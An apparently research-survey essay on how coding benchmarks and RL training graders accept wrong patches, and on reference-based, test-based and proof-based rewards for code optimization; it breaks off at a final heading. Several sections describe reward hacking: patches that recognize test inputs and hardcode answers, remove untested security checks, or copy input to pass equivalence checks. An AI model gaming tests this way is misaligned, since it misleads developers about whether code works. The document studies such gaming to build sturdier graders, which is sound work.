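In many environments for coding models, the task is to fix a bug rather than to make code faster. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 such tasks, takes bug reports from real Python projects and uses the developers' fixes as references. But a fix can differ from the reference and still be correct, because bug reports rarely specify every detail.

*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes PatchDiff, an audit of 877 AI-written fixes that had passed the benchmark's tests. Running all the projects' own tests showed that 68 were wrong. Generated tests, which compared each fix with the developers' fix, flagged 260, including 215 that the projects' tests had not caught. The auditors examined 77 of the flagged fixes by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 right, but could not decide about the other 51.

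In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to remove that uncertainty by using the task description as well as the reference. A language model lists the task's requirements and writes tests for those the submission may not meet. A test counts only if the reference passes it, the submission fails it, and a second model also judges that the task requires the behaviour. By this standard, 34.4% of 4,487 submissions that had passed their benchmarks' tests were wrong. The rate was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified and 43.5% on DeepSWE, which uses new tests written to avoid the weaknesses of older ones.

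One of those submissions added a way to assign values to a list in reverse order. It worked when the values came from a different list, but when a list was assigned to itself in reverse, the code overwrote some values before reading them, so [1, 2, 3] became [1, 2, 1]. None of the benchmark's tests assigned a list to itself.

### Tests that reward wrong patches

Weak tests do more damage in training, where passing earns a reward. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had a language model write deliberately wrong patches for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, then compared the behaviour of each passing patch with that of the correct fix. The June version reported that wrong patches passed the tests on 28.6% of the tasks. Later checks reduced this to 22.4%, because on three tasks the only passing patches were the correct fix.

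Those attacks came from Claude Sonnet 4. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, a patch that behaved differently from the fix passed the tests on an average of 57.8% of tasks, so the rate depends on the attacker as much as on the tests. Both models had seen the beginning of the correct fix. Without it, Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 32.0% of tasks.

Rajan also examined solutions that had passed their tests and that researchers had then used to train an open coding model. This is better evidence about ordinary training, since nobody had asked for wrong answers. Of 873 solutions whose text differed from the reference:

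- 60.7% behaved differently on some input.
- 19.4% behaved differently on an input that the bug report described.
- 6.9% were wrong, in the judgment of a language model that reviewed those differences.

Two further training sets had rates of 5.4% and 2.3%.

Some of the wrong patches passed by recognizing the test, or the few values it used, and giving the expected answer only there. Others fixed the tested case but not the rest of the bug report. A few removed a security check that no test covered. Comparing outputs on new inputs can expose all of these errors, provided the inputs reach the cases the patches mishandle.

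Rajan warns against letting language models audit the tests without running any code. When a model wrote new tests to block the wrong patches, 65 of the 105 that gave a clear result failed on the correct fix. A second model judged whether each new test would catch the wrong patch it targeted. Rajan could check 61 of the favourable verdicts by running the code, and only 31 were right. In one trial the judge reported that seven of eight tasks were repaired, but only one was. The 6.9% figure has a similar weakness, because models made the final judgments and no person reviewed them. A second model agreed with the first on 79% of cases.

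### Why these rates cannot be pooled

| Study | Task | What counted as a failure | Failures | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dristi and Dwyer | Make Python code faster or simpler | Any different output | 26% | Rewrites that ran |
| Wang and colleagues | Make code faster | Any difference from the original | 28% | All rewrites |
| Taneja and colleagues | Vectorize loops | A counterexample from Alive2 | 30% | Loops that passed random tests |
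| Xu and colleagues | Add compiler rules | Incorrect or slower code, or an optimizer failure | 1.5% to 3% | Test cases that Alive2 could decide |
| Yao and colleagues | Fix bugs and add features | A failed test of a stated requirement | 34% | Submissions that passed their tests |
| Rajan | Fix bugs | A difference that a model judged wrong | 6.9% | Training solutions that passed their tests |

Averaging these rates would be meaningless because they are shares of different things. A patch that fails one test case in a hundred counts as a 1% failure in one study and as a complete failure in another. Some studies include code that the existing tests would have rejected, while others start from code that passed them.

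The rule for calling a difference an error can matter even more. Yao and colleagues rejected 43.5% of the DeepSWE submissions that had passed their tests, while Rajan confirmed errors in only 12 of 1,344 such submissions (0.9%). The submissions came from different sets of models, but much of the gap probably comes from the rule. In Rajan's data, 542 of the 1,344 submissions (40%) gave a different answer from the reference on something the task required. Two models both flagged 47 of these as wrong, and a stricter review confirmed 12, which Rajan treats as a lower bound.

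A fast path has to match the original, so most of this disagreement doesn't apply to it, and the most relevant figures are for rewrites meant to preserve behaviour. The rate is about one in seven for recent models editing code in place. For older models on short programs, about one in eighteen rewrites changed behaviour and still passed the existing tests.

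## Comparison with a reference as a training reward

When a grader accepts a wrong rewrite during training, the reward makes the model more likely to write similar ones. Many training setups already use a reference program to prevent this. The weakest setups compare the model's code with the reference's text, and the strongest give full reward only for a proof that the two programs behave alike.

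Comparing text takes little compute because nothing has to run. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, a survey of more than 50 papers, list SWE-RL as a system that scores bug fixes by similarity instead of running tests. But similar code can behave differently. The guards "n < 65536" and "n <= 65536" differ by one character, and only the first is right. Different code can also behave the same way, as the repaired summing formula does when it returns the same sums as the loop. Masud and colleagues recommend running the code wherever possible and using similarity only as a supplement.

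### Stored outputs

Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Assembly Code Performance with Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, trained the model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to speed up assembly code that the GCC compiler had already optimized at its -O3 level. The model received each C program along with GCC's assembly for it. The 8,072 programs came from programming contests, and each had about nine test inputs.

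Many of these programs solved their contest problems incorrectly, so the official outputs could not serve as a reference. The researchers instead ran each original program on its inputs and stored the results. The new assembly therefore had to reproduce the original program's behaviour, including its bugs, as a fast path should.

They tried two rewards, where the speedup is the running time of GCC's code divided by that of the model's code and α is a constant:

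| Outcome | Reward with partial credit | Speedup-only reward |
|---|---|---|
| Does not compile | −1 | 0 |
| Fails at least one test | Share of tests passed | 0 |
| Passes every test | 1 + α × speedup | Speedup |

Before training, the model's code passed every test for 61.0% of 200 held-out programs, and the average speedup was 1.10×. The reward with partial credit raised these figures to 94.5% and 1.38×, and the speedup-only reward raised them to 96.0% and 1.47×. The averages count failed or slower code as 1×, since a user could keep GCC's version. Wei and colleagues think partial credit was unnecessary because the model already passed so often.

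One program used a loop to count the 1 bits in a number. GCC kept the loop, but some of the other models in the comparison, including GPT-4o, replaced it with popcnt, a single processor instruction for the same job. The replacement is correct for every input, but nine tests could not have established that. Even if the nine inputs were independent random draws, passing every test would show, with 95% confidence, only that the probability of a mismatch was below about 28%. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee correctness.

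Fang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-VeriOpt*, criticise the method for relying on GCC's -O3 code in the prompt. In Wei and colleagues' own experiments, the trained model's pass rate fell from 96.0% to zero without that code, so the model cannot compile C by itself. The untrained model also scored zero without it, so the result does not show that training taught the model to depend on GCC's code. This dependence matters less for fast paths, because a programmer who wants one already has the slow code to put in the prompt.

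### Agreement among human solutions

When a model has to write a program from scratch, there is no original to run. Contest problems do come with many human solutions, though, and Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, used these as a joint reference. Their dataset, DMC-Optim, starts from the 12,275 problems in CodeContests, whose original tests let some wrong programs pass. They rebuilt the tests as follows:

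1. Run the human solutions on the existing tests to confirm which ones are correct.
2. Have a language model write ten input generators for each problem, and draw 15 inputs from each.
3. Keep the inputs on which the human solutions agree.
4. Remove tests that cause too many timeouts or exceptions, correct the labels of solutions that the new tests contradict, and drop problems with few correct solutions or many wrong ones that had passed.

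This added 430,215 tests of correctness and 352,740 tests of speed, and left 2,723 problems.

The third step removes invalid inputs, but it probably also removes some of the most useful ones. If an input causes an overflow in half of the human solutions, their outputs differ and the step discards the test. Chambon and colleagues accepted losing some good tests to make the remaining ones more reliable. The step also can't detect a mistake that all the solutions share.

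The original tests took 0.088 seconds on average, so a small disturbance on the machine could outweigh the difference between a good algorithm and a bad one. The speed tests therefore use much larger inputs. Even so, only 1,302 of the problems had human solutions whose running times differed enough to rank. The timings also had to come from separate machines, because when unchanged programs were timed on the machines running the training, a program's rank among the human solutions moved by 41 percentage points on average.

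### Why speed should pay only after correctness

Suppose a reward gives one point for correct code and one point for fast code. A summing function that returns 0 for every n is as fast as possible, so it earns one point. That is as much as a correct but slow loop earns, and the function is much easier to write. If the reward gives the speed point only when the code is correct, the function that returns 0 earns nothing.

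Chambon and colleagues tested several ways of combining the two. The table gives their results for Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. Code counts as "fast" if it is correct and its speed ranks in the faster half of the human solutions.

| Training reward | Correct | Correct and fast |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness, original tests | 43.5% | 18.0% |
| Correctness, with the new tests | 46.9% | 20.6% |
| Speed alone | 0.0% | 0.0% |
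| Correctness and speed as separate tasks | 30.3% | 21.8% |
| Correctness plus speed | 35.8% | 25.4% |
| Speed credit for correct code only | 47.6% | 29.8% |
| One reward for code both correct and fast | 46.2% | 31.3% |

When speed was the only goal, the model stopped writing correct programs. Adding the two rewards produced more fast programs than training on correctness alone, but lowered correctness by 11 percentage points compared with the new tests alone. Only the last two rewards, which require correctness first, made the model's code faster without a large loss of correctness.

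The last reward also worked on two larger models. The share of programs that were both correct and fast rose from 21.1% to 39.6% for Qwen 2.5 32B and from 30.7% to 50.4% for Meta's CWM 32B. Part of these gains came from better tests, since training on correctness alone with the new tests raised the shares to 28.7% and 35.6%. That training made Qwen 2.5 32B's programs correct 60.0% of the time, compared with 55.7% with the speed reward. Chambon and colleagues say the gains left correctness intact, which is true compared with training on the original tests. A version of the reward that graded correct code by its speed kept Qwen's correctness at 59.3%, and 37.6% of the programs were both correct and fast.

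Strict rewards can also give the model too little to learn from. In this kind of training, the model makes several attempts at each problem, here 16, and the training favours those that score above the group's average, so the model learns nothing when all 16 get the same score. Early in training, this happened with 40% to 50% of the groups when only correct and fast code was rewarded. Wei and colleagues may have had less trouble with an all-or-nothing reward because their model started out passing 61% of the time.

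### Running the original function

The methods so far compare a program's outputs with answers collected beforehand. A grader can instead run the reference alongside the new code. In *R2E*, Jain, Shetty and colleagues (2024) built such tests for Python functions from GitHub. A language model writes the inputs and whatever the function needs to run, such as files or a database connection. The test calls both the new function and the original and compares their results, so the model never has to predict an output.

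One of these functions lists the recordings of radio signals in a set of folders. Its test fills a temporary directory with small files and runs both versions of the function on it. The test checks only that both versions return the same number of results, with the same size in bytes and byte offset for each, so it would miss an error in any other field.

Jain and colleagues check each test by using it to compare the original function with itself. If the comparison fails, the test is faulty. For functions that depend only on their own file, 52% of the tests passed this check, compared with 35% when the language model also had to predict the outputs. For functions that depend on other files, the rates were closer, at 35% and 31%. About a quarter of the errors in the rejected tests were failed comparisons, often because a plain equality check doesn't suit complicated objects.

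The new code can call the original function in these tests, so a model could pass by doing only that. A reward for speed would discourage this, since a function that only calls the original cannot be faster than it.

R2E provides 246 tasks for evaluating models. Its creators expected the method to be useful for producing training data too, but their later training work mostly relied on ordinary tests. *Synthesizing Executable Specifications to Improve AI Programming Agents* (Jain, 2026), a dissertation that covers R2E and the later work, describes a coding agent whose only reward came from a project's test suite. It also describes using behaviour checks to filter training data, rather than to evaluate or reward a model. A model rewrote training programs in a cleaner style, and the researchers kept a rewrite only if it passed the original program's tests. Training on 15% of the cleaned programs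 worked as well as training on the full original dataset.

### A proof as part of the reward

Fang and colleagues put Alive2, which tries to prove that one piece of LLVM code refines another, into the reward itself. They trained Qwen-3B, a model with only three billion parameters, to do the work of InstCombine, LLVM's component for peephole rewrites. The model receives an unoptimized function and writes a faster one. The reward in the first part of the training is

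r = t(1 + a(1 + m)) + b,

where

- t is 1 if the answer has the required format, and 0 otherwise;
- a is 1 if Alive2 proves the new code correct, and 0 otherwise;
- m is 1 if the code is identical to InstCombine's, and 0 otherwise;
- b is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how closely the text resembles InstCombine's, using BLEU, a score originally developed for translations.

Here are three possible answers, all in the right format, with plausible values for b:

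| Answer | t | a | m | b | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstCombine's code exactly | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 × (1 + 1 × 2) + 1 = 4 |
| The input, unchanged | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 × (1 + 1 × 1) + 0.4 = 2.4 |
| Almost InstCombine's code, but wrong | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 × (1 + 0) + 0.9 = 1.9 |

Code that is proved correct and in the right format earns at least 2, and unproved code earns at most 2. Resembling InstCombine's code therefore cannot make up for being wrong, but it gives the model some guidance when all its attempts fail.

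This reward uses two references. The input function determines whether the code is correct, and InstCombine's output provides an example of a good optimization.

### Equivalence alone rewards doing nothing

A model can pass any equivalence test by returning its input unchanged. Before training, Qwen-3B was tested on 4,386 functions. Alive2 verified 73.2% of its answers, but 56.8% of all its answers were copies of the input. Only 16.4% were both verified and different from the input, and only 1.2% were faster. InstCombine had changed every one of these functions, so each copy was a missed optimization.

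If the reward left out m and b and scored only format and proof, r = t(1 + a), a copy would always get 2. A real attempt that succeeds with probability q would get 1 + q on average, which is never more than 2, so the reward would not favor changing anything.

The other two terms change this. With the values in the table, a copy earns 2.4, and an attempt that produces either InstCombine's exact code or the wrong code earns 4q + 1.9(1 − q) on average. The attempt earns more when q is above about 24%.

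Fang and colleagues also used Alive2's error messages in training:

1. Train the original model with the reward r, and collect its failed attempts with Alive2's explanations of what went wrong.
2. Train a fresh copy of the model on worked examples. Some contain the right answer at once, and others contain a failed attempt, Alive2's message and the corrected code.
3. Train the result with r again, plus an extra reward for predicting Alive2's verdict on its own first attempt.
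4. Switch to a reward for speed.

The verification rate can be misleading. The model from the first step produced faster code overall than the untrained model because it copied less, yet Alive2 verified fewer of its answers, only 50.1%.

The full training had these results:

| Answer | Untrained | After step 3 | After step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified by Alive2 | 73.2% | 89.5% | 89.9% |
| Copy of the input (included above) | 56.8% | 1.4% | 1.5% |
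| Changed the function's behaviour | 4.2% | 5.2% | 5.4% |
| Invalid code | 21.1% | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| No verdict | 1.5% | 1.6% | 1.5% |

The share of answers that changed the function's behaviour rose slightly, but only because the model attempted far more optimizations. Excluding copies, invalid code and answers without a verdict, the share of wrong answers fell from about 20% to 6%. When a proof fails, the system can return the original function, so a wrong answer results only in a missed optimization.

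Copying had almost disappeared before the speed reward began, so the reward for resembling InstCombine and the worked examples were what curbed it in this experiment. Both require an existing optimizer to imitate, and a programmer adding a new fast path may not have one.

### Paying only for proved speed

The reward in the fourth step needs no example to imitate. It uses the speedup u, which is the estimated running time of the unoptimized function divided by that of the new one. The reward is zero if Alive2 has not proved the new code correct or if u is at most 1. Otherwise it is

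[min(1, (u − 1)/(U − 1))]^γ.

Fang and colleagues set the cap U at the 80th percentile of InstCombine's speedups on the training functions. Any speedup above U earns the full reward of 1. The exponent γ is greater than 1, so large speedups earn disproportionately more than small ones. With U = 3 and γ = 2, for example, code that is twice as fast earns 0.25 and code that is three times as fast earns 1.

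A copy has a speedup of exactly 1, so its reward is zero. The speedup-only reward of Wei and colleagues instead gives about 1 to a copy of GCC's code, which passes every test. Under that reward, attempting a program that would run 1.47 times as fast has a higher expected reward than copying only if the attempt succeeds more than 68% of the time. At least three-quarters of their model's programs ran at least 1.21 times as fast as GCC's, so the model did not just copy. But on harder code, where attempts fail more often, a reward of zero for copies should matter more.

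After this step, the model's code was 2.30 times as fast as the unoptimized code on average, compared with 2.39 times for InstCombine. The model did better than InstCombine on 20.1% of the functions, worse on 22.6% and equally well on the rest. In one function that stored zeros in a structure and read them back, InstCombine left the stores and the read in place, while the model reduced the function to "return 0". In another, InstCombine reduced the calculation to the constant −159, while the model left seven arithmetic instructions. Choosing the better version of each function gave code 17% faster than InstCombine's.

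These speedups are estimates, because Fang and colleagues added up LLVM's figures for how long each instruction takes instead of timing the code. This avoids the noise that Chambon and colleagues had trouble with, and it is reasonable for short sequences of instructions. But it ignores how often each instruction runs, so it would misjudge most changes to loops. The 2.30× speedup over unoptimized code also can't be compared with the 1.47× speedup for assembly code, which is relative to GCC's best output.

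### Functions the prover could not decide

Fang and colleagues trained only on functions where Alive2 could prove InstCombine's output correct. They excluded functions where Alive2 found a difference, detected undefined behaviour or ran out of time, as well as very long functions. This left 34,190 training pairs, and they built the test set the same way.

The 89.9% therefore applies to functions that Alive2 was already known to handle. When Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on LLVM's changes to five real programs, it proved only about 22% of them correct. On code like that, a reward based on Alive2 would often be zero for a good optimization, and training would favor changes that are easy to prove correct.

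Fang and colleagues found a couple of test functions on which Alive2 gave the wrong answer, probably because it checks only a limited number of loop iterations. This had little effect because InstCombine rarely changes loops in complicated ways, but a reward for speeding up larger programs would encourage such changes. A model that replaced the summing loop f with the unguarded formula g could then earn the full reward, since Alive2 misses the overflow at any practical iteration limit.

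*LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026) describes a tool, Trivet, that could help with both problems. A language model fills in parts of a proof, which the proof assistant Lean then checks, so a proof about a loop need not stop after a fixed number of iterations. In the paper's comparison, Alive2 validated only 20 of 30 LLVM rewrites that had no loops and used fixed-size integers, which leaves much room for improvement.

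### Proofs after training

A proof can also protect users without being part of the reward. Singh, Feng and Saha (2026), in *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization*, trained a model to imitate Wyvern, an optimizer that delays computing a function's argument until the program needs it. This saves time if the argument often goes unused, but wastes time if the program usually needs it. Alive2 checked the model's code only after training, and the model had to try again whenever a check failed. Nineteen programs failed at first, most only because of invalid syntax, and all passed after two to nine further rounds.

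The accepted code was safe, but its average running time was almost twice that of Wyvern's code, and only 9.8% of the test programs ran at least as fast. The model never applied the optimization more often than Wyvern did. In about three-quarters of the programs, it applied the optimization less often and the result was slower.

Singh and colleagues attribute this caution partly to the verification. That seems unlikely, because Alive2 had no influence on the training and only 19 programs failed a check. A simpler explanation is that Wyvern had left 1,692 of the 2,307 functions in the training data unchanged, so a model that imitated it would learn that doing nothing is usually right. The experiment differs too much from LLM-VeriOpt to show the effect of adding the proof to the reward, which Singh and colleagues suggest trying next.

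*Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (Ye, Ghai and colleagues, 2026) defines a task whose score could serve as a training reward, although the paper uses it only to test existing agents. An agent receives a function f written in Lean and must produce a faster function with a proof that the two agree on every input. The score is the running time, and code without a proof doesn't count. An agent may also write a guarded fast path, with f as the fallback, if it proves that the fast code matches f wherever the guard holds.

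The agents produced faster, proved versions of 156 out of 189 short functions. Half of the speedups were below about 1.12×, but a few were very large. In one case, an agent replaced an exponential-time search with one that stored intermediate results. Unlike Alive2's proofs, the agents' proofs hold for any number of iterations. However, an agent must find the proof itself, so it may have to give up a fast version that it cannot prove.

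Few real programs are written in Lean, so Ye and colleagues had agents translate 17 applications from C, C++, Go and Rust. The agents then made 92 proved improvements, which sped up 47 of 51 typical uses of these applications, by about 12% on average. The proofs cover only the change from each Lean translation to its faster version. The researchers used differential testing to check that each translation matched the original program.

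## What a coding environment could require of a fast path

Suppose a coding environment asks an agent to speed up the summing loop f without changing its results. The grader could demand more than a pass on a few stored tests, for example one of these:

- The submission must match a hidden copy of f on fresh inputs.
- The submission must keep the original code as a fallback that the program can still call.
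- The agent must also hand in a plain version and a harness that compares it with the fast one.
- The agent must prove that the new code is equivalent to f.

Say the visible tests are n = 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and the grader receives three submissions:

```c
uint32_t table(uint32_t n) {
    if (n == 1) return 1;
    if (n == 10) return 55;
    if (n == 100) return 5050;
    if (n == 1000) return 500500;
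    return 0;
}
uint32_t wrong_guard(uint32_t n) { return n <= 65536 ? g(n) : f(n); }
uint32_t right_guard(uint32_t n) { return n <  65536 ? g(n) : f(n); }
```

All three pass the visible tests. The requirements treat them differently:

| Requirement | `table` | `wrong_guard` | `right_guard` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a hidden f on 1,000 random inputs | Fails | Passes 98.9% of the time | Passes |
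| Keep f as the fallback | Becomes correct, but no faster on new inputs | Still wrong at 65,536 | Passes |
| Pass the agent's own harness | Depends on the harness | Depends on the harness | Should pass |
| Come with a proof | No proof exists | No proof exists | Passes if the agent finds a proof |

### A hidden reference and fresh inputs

The grader draws 1,000 values of n at random, runs f and the submission on each, and gives no reward if any result differs. `table` is right on only five of the 92,682 allowed inputs (the four tests and n = 0), so a single random input nearly always catches it. `wrong_guard` is wrong on only one input and usually passes, so training would reward it almost as often as the correct version.

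Whoever writes the grader can fix this by adding values where integer code tends to break. Every power of two up to 65,536, with the numbers on either side, comes to only 48 inputs and is certain to catch `wrong_guard`. If a rare fault lies somewhere less predictable, catching it still depends on luck.

This requirement gives the agent nothing extra to do and works in any programming language, but it needs a trustworthy f and the computing time to run it.

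### Right answers from a table

If the last line of `table` returned f(n) instead of 0, the four special cases would still be there only because of the tests, but every answer would be right. No comparison of outputs would find a mismatch, however many inputs it used. A proof requirement would not stop this version either, because the two functions would be equal.

The special cases do users little harm, but they could earn a large reward for speed if the grader timed the code on the visible tests. The grader can avoid this by timing the code on inputs the agent has not seen, where this version runs the same loop as before. Ye and colleagues, whose agents had to prove each speedup correct, withheld the timing inputs for this reason. They point out that when a proof is required, showing an agent some of the inputs can affect which inputs run fast but not whether the code is correct.

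A grader could also search the code for branches on particular values, but legitimate fast paths contain them too. One program in Ye and colleagues' study had a function for powers of ten that entered its multiplication loop even when the exponent was zero. The agent added a branch that returned the answer at once, which made the function 9.29 times as fast on timing inputs that included zero. A branch that returns a memorised test answer has the same form. The zero-exponent branch is useful only if zero exponents are common in real use, so the timing inputs should resemble real ones.

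### The original code as a fallback

Under this requirement, the agent submits only the fast code g and the guard P, and the grader combines them with its own copy of f, so the result cannot be wrong on inputs outside the guard. `table` then becomes the harmless version with correct answers.

A separate guard function also makes testing easier. The grader can count how many inputs the guard accepts, which exposes a fast path that never runs. If the guard is a single threshold, the grader can find it by binary search. The guard of `wrong_guard` holds at 0 and fails at 92,681, so binary search finds the last input it accepts, 65,536, in at most 17 steps. Comparing h with f at that input reveals the bug, even if the grader's author knows nothing about powers of two. This method doesn't work for a guard that depends on several variables, because there is no single threshold to find.

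The program has to evaluate the guard on every call, and someone has to maintain two versions of the code. The fallback is also sometimes pointless. If an agent submitted the repaired summing formula with a guard that always holds, f would never run, and the grader would have to rely on comparison alone.

### A harness from the agent

An agent that writes a plain version and a comparison harness can find its own mistakes before submitting, and the project keeps the harness afterwards. This is most useful when no slow version exists yet. The harness is weak evidence for a grader, because an agent that misreads the task can put the same mistake in both versions. A harness that tries only 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 would also pass all three submissions.

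The grader therefore has to test the harness:

1. Give it the trusted reference in place of the fast code. The harness must accept it.
2. Give it a placeholder that always returns 0. The harness must reject it.
3. Give it versions of correct code with small deliberate errors, called planted faults. The harness must reject those too.

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) used a similar rule in an environment where a model could write the test that decided its reward. They called a test harmful if it passed a placeholder, rejected the reference solution or was weaker than the real tests. They counted a harmful test as reward hacking even when the model's solution was correct.

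Here are four faults that a grader might plant in `right_guard`, with the chance that 1,000 random inputs expose each:

| Planted fault | Inputs that give a wrong answer | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| The sum stops at n − 1 | 92,681 | Almost 100% |
| No guard | 27,146 | Almost 100% |
| Guard "n at most 65,536" | 1 | 1.1% |
| Guard "n below 60,000" | 0 | 0% |

The third fault shows that the harness needs boundary values. The last change is harmless because it only sends more inputs to the loop, so penalising a harness for accepting it would be unfair. *MIST-RL* (2026), which trains models to write tests, tries to filter out such changes with simple rules, such as requiring a changed constant to differ from the original. That rule would not remove this change, because 60,000 differs from 65,536.

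Planted faults should also resemble real mistakes, because otherwise a harness could score well by catching errors that nobody would make. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) asks for faults in a rule that someone rewriting the program could plausibly get wrong, and forbids faults that are triggered by checking for the test's own inputs.

*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of vetting part of the reward. The agent writes a bug fix and a test for it. The reward for the test is the share of faulty versions it detects, plus 0.5 if it detects them all. The grader subtracts 0.5 if the test accepts a wrong fix by the agent and 0.25 if it rejects a right one. A test that detects three of four faulty versions and incurs no penalty earns 0.75. A correct fix earns 3 points, and all the other terms together can vary by at most 2.6, so a wrong fix never outscores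 a right one, however good its test is. The researchers counted a version as faulty only if the hidden tests rejected it, which excluded harmless changes.

After training, the agent's tests rejected 87.4% of incorrect fixes, up from 73.0% after an earlier stage that only imitated good examples. Of the fixes the tests accepted, 41.7% were correct, up from 26.8% before any training. Most accepted fixes were still wrong, so a grader could not use these tests as its only evidence.

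A good test for a bug fix should fail on the old code and pass on the new. In a separate experiment without training, Mohsin and colleagues ran each agent's test on both versions and gave no credit to tests that passed on both. But a test for a fast path should pass on both versions, so checking whether it can detect errors requires planting faults in the code.

### GCC as a reference for a team of agents

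Agents can also use a reference that somebody else supplies. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how sixteen agents worked at once on the compiler that Regehr later tested with random programs. When they reached the Linux kernel, they all hit the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes.

Carlini solved this by using GCC as a known-good compiler. A new harness compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug was not in the agents' share of the files. If it broke, the harness could recompile some of those files with GCC and try again. Each agent could then work on a different bug. Halving the number of suspect files with each build would find one faulty file among 1,024 in ten builds. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding those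 required delta debugging.

The harness checked only whether the kernel worked, so a wrongly compiled file that did not break the kernel would have passed. Carlini warns that the verifier has to be "nearly perfect", or the agents will solve the wrong problem. The finished compiler passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, yet random programs readily exposed miscompilations. Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, read the compiler's source code and concluded in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026) that several design choices seemed aimed at passing tests rather than at general solutions. GCC could have supplied the expected output for any number of random programs, but Carlini describes using it as a reference only for the kernel.

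### A proof of equivalence

Ye and colleagues require a proof in Lean that covers every allowed input. This rules out both `table` and `wrong_guard`, because each gives a wrong answer on at least one allowed input. For a guarded fast path, the proof only needs to show that g matches f wherever the guard holds.

Before accepting a proof, a checker copies the submission into a fresh project where the original function is unchanged to the last byte. It then makes sure that:

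- the proof assumes nothing beyond three standard axioms, so the agent cannot leave a gap or assume the conclusion;
- the code that will run is the code in the proof, with no substitute;
- Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks proofs, has verified every step.

Even with a proof, the compiler and other software that runs the program must be correct. The proof covers only behaviour that Lean defines, which includes exceptions and changes to a program's internal state but not reading files or using a network.

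The agents, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, needed a second attempt for 21 of the 156 functions they sped up. The three largest speedups, up to 128,292-fold, came from using formulas in place of loops that add numbers, as g does. Lean's natural numbers have no maximum size, so a formula for them needs no guard against overflow. With 32-bit integers, the agent could not finish the proof until it added a correct guard.

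Other proofs needed an extra fact about the problem. One function looked for an element that makes up more than half of a list, and counted every element before choosing. The agent's version stops as soon as one count passes half the length, which made it 3.74 times as fast. To justify stopping early, the agent proved that the counts of two different elements cannot add up to more than the length of the list.

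Only 71 of the 189 functions became more than 1.25 times as fast, including 38 that became more than twice as fast. Timing noise could explain some of the smallest gains. An earlier experiment that Ye and colleagues cite timed pairs of identical programs and found an average apparent speedup of 1.12 times. Ye and colleagues reduced the noise by running the old and new versions in nine pairs and alternating the order.

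The main drawback of requiring a proof is the search for one. When an attempt fails, the agent does not know whether the code is wrong or the proof is incomplete. An agent could waste a lot of time trying to prove `wrong_guard` correct when one test at 65,536 would expose the bug. Ye and colleagues did not run the same agents without the proof requirement, so the results do not show how much speed they lost to it.

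### Porting existing programs to Lean

A proof that preserves the behaviour of a bad translation is worth little. Ye and colleagues therefore built a system called Aqueduct, which compares each Lean translation, or port, with the original program:

1. Three agents port the program using different strategies, so that their mistakes differ.
2. Three other agents write tests, aiming at code that no test has run, boundary inputs, and inputs on which the ports disagree.
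3. An ordinary program, the controller, runs the tests on the original and all three ports. It compares their output, exit status, changes to files and timeouts, and picks the port that agrees best with the original.
4. Repair agents work on the remaining mismatches. The controller accepts a repair only if it fixes a failure and breaks nothing, and it hides some of the tests from the repair agents.
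5. Testing and repair alternate until the port passes everything or the budget runs out. The controller then checks the port for calls to the original and for hardcoded answers.

This design follows the rule that "no agent judges its own work". Agents write the ports and the tests, but the controller runs programs to decide what to keep.

Ye and colleagues ported 40 programs and scored the ports on hidden tests that the original programs passed. Aqueduct's ports passed 87.68% of the tests, compared with 68.17% for a single agent. Much of the difference came from nine programs for which the single agent's port passed no tests. On the other programs, Aqueduct mainly did better on rare combinations of options, malformed inputs and the exact wording of error messages. Using only the best of the three porting strategies lowered the score to 72.96%, and leaving out planted faults when writing tests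 lowered it by about 10 points.

When the researchers planted 36 faults in nine of the original programs, the tests that the agents wrote caught 28 and the hidden tests caught 17. But in a wider audit of 190 faults, the agents' tests caught only 53%. They can also miss errors that the hidden tests catch. The port of 7zip, a file-compression program, passed 541 of the agents' 579 tests (93%) but only 63% of the hidden ones.

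The proved speedups are relative to the Lean ports, which were much slower than the original programs. The 17 ports that the agents sped up still took about seven times as long as the originals on average. For now, someone who needs a fast program would be better off keeping the original.

### Keeping the grader and reference out of reach

These requirements mean little if the submission can change the reference, read the expected answers or interfere with the comparison. The usual precaution is to take only the submitted code and run it in a separate environment that the agent has never touched. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes doing this for software tasks. The company also removed later versions of each project from the agent's environment, since they could contain the solution. For some other tasks, the agent and the grader originally shared an environment,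 but the company separated them because this was too easy to exploit. *CodeMidas* (2026) goes further and has an agent search each task for leftover traces of the solution before training begins.

An agent writing a guarded fast path needs to read and call the original code. It can have its own copy, as long as the grader runs another copy that the agent cannot alter. Calling the original is legitimate here, but in a porting task it would defeat the purpose, because the grader would be comparing the original with itself.

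Reflection AI also checks that the grader works. For some of its tasks, the reference solution must get full marks in five runs and a script that does nothing must get zero in five. *CodeMidas* requires two failures from the unsolved starting code and four passes from the reference, all in fresh environments. These checks catch badly broken graders, but a grader that wrongly rejects the reference one time in ten would still accept it in all five runs 59% of the time. For a fast path, doing nothing means submitting the original code, which is correct, so it should get zero for speed, not for correctness.

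### The cost of running the reference

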